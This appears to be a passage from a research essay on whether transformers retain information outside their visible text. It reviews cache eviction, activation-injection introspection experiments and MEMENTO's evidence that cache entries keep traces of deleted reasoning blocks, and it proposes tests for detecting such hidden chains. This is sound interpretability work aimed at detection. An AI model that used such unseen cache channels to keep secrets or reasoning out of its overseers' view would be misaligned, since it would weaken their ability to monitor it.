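Long texts fill a computer's memory, so many systems evict old tokens from the cache. Eviction deletes those tokens' keys and values, but the model may have already used them to compute the cache entries of later tokens, which remain. *SelKV* (2026), a paper on cache compression, therefore overstates the loss when it describes eviction as permanently destroying the information that the discarded tokens carry. Eviction still loses a lot. In tests by Qasim and colleagues, models using five eviction methods reproduced only 5–28% of the tokens that they generated with a full cache, though this measure can exaggerate the loss because a single changed token can alter everything after it.

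Editing has a similar effect. In the order-status example, the visible text gave the new status while the cache still held the conclusion drawn from the old one. A reader of the edited text could not have predicted that conclusion.

**Attention windows.** If every layer can attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, each layer can move information forward by up to 4,095 positions. With 24 such layers, the top state could depend on words about 98,000 positions back, far outside any window. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 has 24 layers with such windows, but its other 8 layers can attend to the whole text, so all its text counts as visible and the zero result applies. The same is true of gpt-oss-120b. StreamingLLM, a method that keeps only the first few tokens and a recent window, can turn an ordinary transformer into a windowed one.

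**Recurrent state.** Models such as Mamba update a fixed-size state at each token instead of keeping a cache that grows with the text. The model cannot access earlier tokens, so the visible text is just the current token, and almost anything the state retains makes the conditional value positive. Measuring how much the state retains about a particular event, and for how long, is more informative.

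*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added a vector for a concept to the states of two models with recurrent layers and asked which word they had injected. The correct word ranked first for 49 of 101 concepts in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron. In the worked example, however, the researchers kept adding the vector while the model processed the question, and they supplied the start of the answer, including the claim to have detected something. The experiment shows that the model can put the content of its state into words, but not how long that content would have lasted without continued injection.

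**Reasoning in vectors.** Some models reason without writing words. In one common design, the network feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a token. A reader of the text cannot see these steps, but without randomness they are functions of the prompt, so the conditional value stays at zero as long as the prompt is visible. It becomes positive if the model adds random noise to the vectors or can no longer attend to the prompt. A Hangman host that used such noise to choose its word and kept the vector could hold a secret that appeared in no text.

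### Injected activations

An experimenter can also put the random secret directly into the network by choosing a concept at random and adding a vector for it to the hidden states, without changing the tokens.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) studied how Claude models recognise words that someone else has put into their answers. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be a random word such as "bread". In the next turn he asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually replied that it was an accident.

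A model might arrive at that reply by inferring from the text what it would have said, or by using what it computed before the word appeared. To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states before the forced word, without changing the text. The model then often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for it. Adding the vector after the forced word, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect. He tested 50 random sentence-word pairs, and the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

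The timing is good evidence that the follow-up answer uses states from before the forced word, but it does not show that those states hold more information than the text in normal use. Without the injection, the states are functions of the tokens, so their mutual information conditional on the tokens is zero. The experiment adds information to the network to find out where the network reads it.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) locates part of this record in the cached keys and values of the user's message. The experimenters swapped these between a vague prompt and a specific one. When the model had freely answered the vague prompt, the cache from the specific prompt could make it report that someone else had written its answer. When they had inserted an answer on a specific topic after the vague prompt, the cache from the matching specific prompt could stop the model from noticing the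 insertion. The swap worked even when made after the model had processed the answer, so the effect did not depend on changing the answer's own states.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, report the conditional information in bits. They worked with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers:

1. They added a vector for one of nine concepts to layers 21–42 while the model processed a fixed first message and a fixed reply.
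2. They removed the vector and kept the cache.
3. They added a second message with a numbered list of the concepts and asked which one they had injected.
4. They read the probabilities of the digits from intermediate layers and computed the mutual information between the injected concept and the answer. They shuffled the list to prevent its order from affecting the result.

All the text was fixed in advance, so any information about the concept had to come through the cache. The estimate was 0.61 bits with a plain prompt and 1.05 bits with a prompt that explained how a model might detect an injection. The maximum possible for nine concepts is 3.17 bits. The highest estimate was 1.66 bits, but it came from the best of 24 prompts, so it probably overstates what a typical prompt would give. The model identified "programming" almost every time and never identified "cats" or "bread".

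These figures measure how much information one particular way of reading the states can extract. An unlimited decoder would probably recover the full 3.17 bits. The gap also appears in the model's own answers. With the plain prompt, the injection raised the probability that the model would say it had detected something only from 0.2% to 0.3%, although intermediate layers already distinguished some of the concepts.

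*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for the attention heads involved in reporting an injected concept. The researchers kept the text fixed and injected a concept at one of ten token positions, or at none. Some heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change, and others in a later layer helped select the position it named. The injected vectors altered keys and values that the middle-layer heads responded to, which is consistent with the influence passing through the key-value cache.

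Researchers disagree about whether this counts as introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) suggests that a model may react to an irregularity and report it without representing its own state as such. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their results may show only that the injected content persisted. Under either interpretation the content did persist, which is what matters for a study of memory.

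### What deleted reasoning leaves behind

Injected vectors are artificial, and those that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used were strong. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which the conditional value can exceed zero in ordinary use. They trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary, called a memento, after each one. The software then deletes the block from the cache, and the model continues from the problem, the summaries and the current block. In the training data, the average block has about 1,150 tokens and the average summary has 194.

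The model writes each summary while the block is still visible, so the summary's keys and values depend on the block as well as on the summary's own words. These keys and values remain in the cache after the block is gone. Kontonis and colleagues call this a dual information stream, with one stream in the words and the other in the cache.

The restart experiment tested whether the second stream matters by running the same Qwen3-8B model on AIME24 in two ways. The normal version kept each summary's cache entries. The restart version discarded the whole cache after each summary and recomputed it from the problem and the summaries alone. The restart left the words of the summary unchanged, but their keys and values no longer reflected the deleted block.

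Accuracy fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The normal version had 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems, and the restart version had 8. Random variation between attempts gives the difference a standard error of at most 3.4 points, so the 15.3-point drop is very unlikely to be chance. With only 30 problems, the size of the drop on other problems is less clear.

The more serious objection is that the restart also gives the model input unlike what it saw in training. During training, the model always computed a summary's cache entries with the block in view, and it never read several summaries in a row. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than from missing information.

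The recomputed cache is not wholly unusual for the model, since any transformer would compute it from the problem followed by a list of notes. But the experiment does not show how much of the 15 points each of the two causes accounts for. Other methods train models to continue from text alone, and a model trained that way on the same data would provide a fair comparison. Kontonis and colleagues say they did not make this comparison because the methods also differ in their data, training and software. The restart result shows that this model depends on the cache it was trained with, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses information about the deleted blocks.

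A second experiment avoids the objection because it recomputes nothing. The researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of recorded solutions to AIME25 problems. They ran the model over this text, deleting each block after its summary as usual, and trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict each digit from a summary's keys and values. No passcode appeared in both the training and the test data. The existing summaries were unrelated to the passcode, so their words could not reveal it.

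The table gives the average accuracy per digit, where chance is 10%, and the lower bound on information about the whole passcode that follows from Fano's inequality:

| Summary | Qwen3-8B | Bits, at least | Qwen3-32B | Bits, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, before the passcode | 10.8% | 0.0 | 10.7% | 0.0 |
| Second, written with the passcode visible | 65.2% | 6.4 | 71.2% | 7.7 |
| Third, after the passcode's deletion | 26.7% | 0.8 | 23.0% | 0.5 |

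A passcode holds 5 × log₂ 10 = 16.6 bits. The digits are independent, so the bounds for the separate digits add up.

The third summary is the direct test, since the model computed it when the passcode was no longer visible, and its keys and values still held at least 0.8 bits about the passcode. The 6.4 bits in the second summary need a different interpretation because the passcode was still in the visible text when the model computed that summary, so the conditional value was zero at that moment. It became positive when the software deleted the block but kept the summary's cache entries, which left at least 6.4 bits about the deleted passage available to every later position.

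These figures show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A passcode does not help solve a mathematics problem, so the task did not require the model to pass it on. Intermediate results from a deleted block might be preserved better, or the model might write the important ones into the summary, so that the cache adds little. The restart experiment shows that the cache affects accuracy, and the passcode experiment shows that it holds information about deleted text. The two results support each other, but they do not establish that this information causes the effect on accuracy.

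In the third summary of Qwen3-8B, the probe's accuracy was 10.8% at the fourth layer and 26.5% at the last. The one-way rule helps explain the difference. The passcode has to pass from its block to the second summary and then to the third, and each transfer moves it up at least one layer. Few routes complete both transfers by the fourth layer.

The same rule limits how many summaries the information can pass through, because a chain from one summary to the next eventually runs out of layers unless the model writes the information out in words. The passcode is easier to decode in the last layer, where it has the least chance of reaching another summary.

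Kontonis and colleagues repeated the test on a toy transformer with 4 layers and 810,000 parameters. It processed sequences of 10 blocks, each with five random digits followed by a three-digit running total, which took the place of the summary. The probe's accuracy was 26.2% one block after the target, 21.4% after two, and about 13% after seven.

A four-layer model has too few layers to pass information along seven summaries one at a time. So either the later summaries read the first summary's entries directly from the cache, or the signal came from the visible text.

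The visible text may explain some of this accuracy. Unless the experimenters broke the link between the digits and the totals, subtracting one running total from the next gives the sum of the five hidden digits. Someone who knew only this sum could guess each digit correctly at most 16.0% of the time. Accuracy exceeds this figure at one and two blocks, but not at seven. The first layer's accuracy of 13.1% also suggests that the text carries information about the digits, because keys and values in the first layer of a standard transformer depend only on the tokens. The toy model is therefore evidence of a hidden channel over short distances only. The passcode experiment does not have this problem, and its accuracy in the early layers is close to chance.

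The probe's accuracy also stayed at 17–19% during training, while the toy model's accuracy on the task rose from 77% to 95%. The researchers take this to mean that the channel comes from the architecture and not from learning, and the blog post *Memento* (Kontonis and colleagues) calls it "architecturally unavoidable". The stable accuracy is weak support, since the visible totals could account for most of the probe's accuracy. The conclusion is still plausible, because even an untrained transformer's states depend on everything they attend to. However, recomputing the cache from the summaries does remove the channel, though it may lower the model's accuracy.

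### How to recognise a hidden chain

A chain of influence outside the visible text should leave four signs, and the passcode design can be extended to check all of them.

First, information should flow only forward in time, so states computed before the secret is introduced should contain no information about it. This was true of the first summary in the Memento experiment. If a probe predicts the secret from such states better than chance, either the training and test data overlap or the secret is related to something else in the text.

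Information should also decline with distance, but the data-processing inequality rules out a rise only if information travels solely along the chain. Memento does not meet this condition, because the model can still attend to the second summary when writing every later one. Deleting the second summary's cache entries once the third is complete would leave later states as the only route. If the curve then stayed flat over many blocks, the most likely explanation would be that the secret had entered the visible text.

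To rule out influence through the visible text, the experimenter must keep that text identical for every value of the secret and fix its tokens in advance, as in any intervention. A probe that receives only this text should then perform at chance. The first layer's keys and values are a convenient input for this check because they contain only the tokens and their positions.

Finally, intervening on the cache should remove the effect or change it predictably. Swapping entries between runs is better than recomputing them, because both sets of entries come from normal operation and the objection to the restart experiment does not apply. In two runs with the same visible text but different passcodes, the experimenter can exchange the second summary's cache entries and recompute everything after them. If those entries carry the passcode forward, a probe on the third summary should then decode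 the other run's passcode.

The same swap could show whether a model uses deleted reasoning to solve problems. The test would need pairs of runs in which the deleted blocks contained different intermediate results but the summaries were identical. If the final answer followed the swapped cache, the model would be relying on a result missing from the text it could still see.
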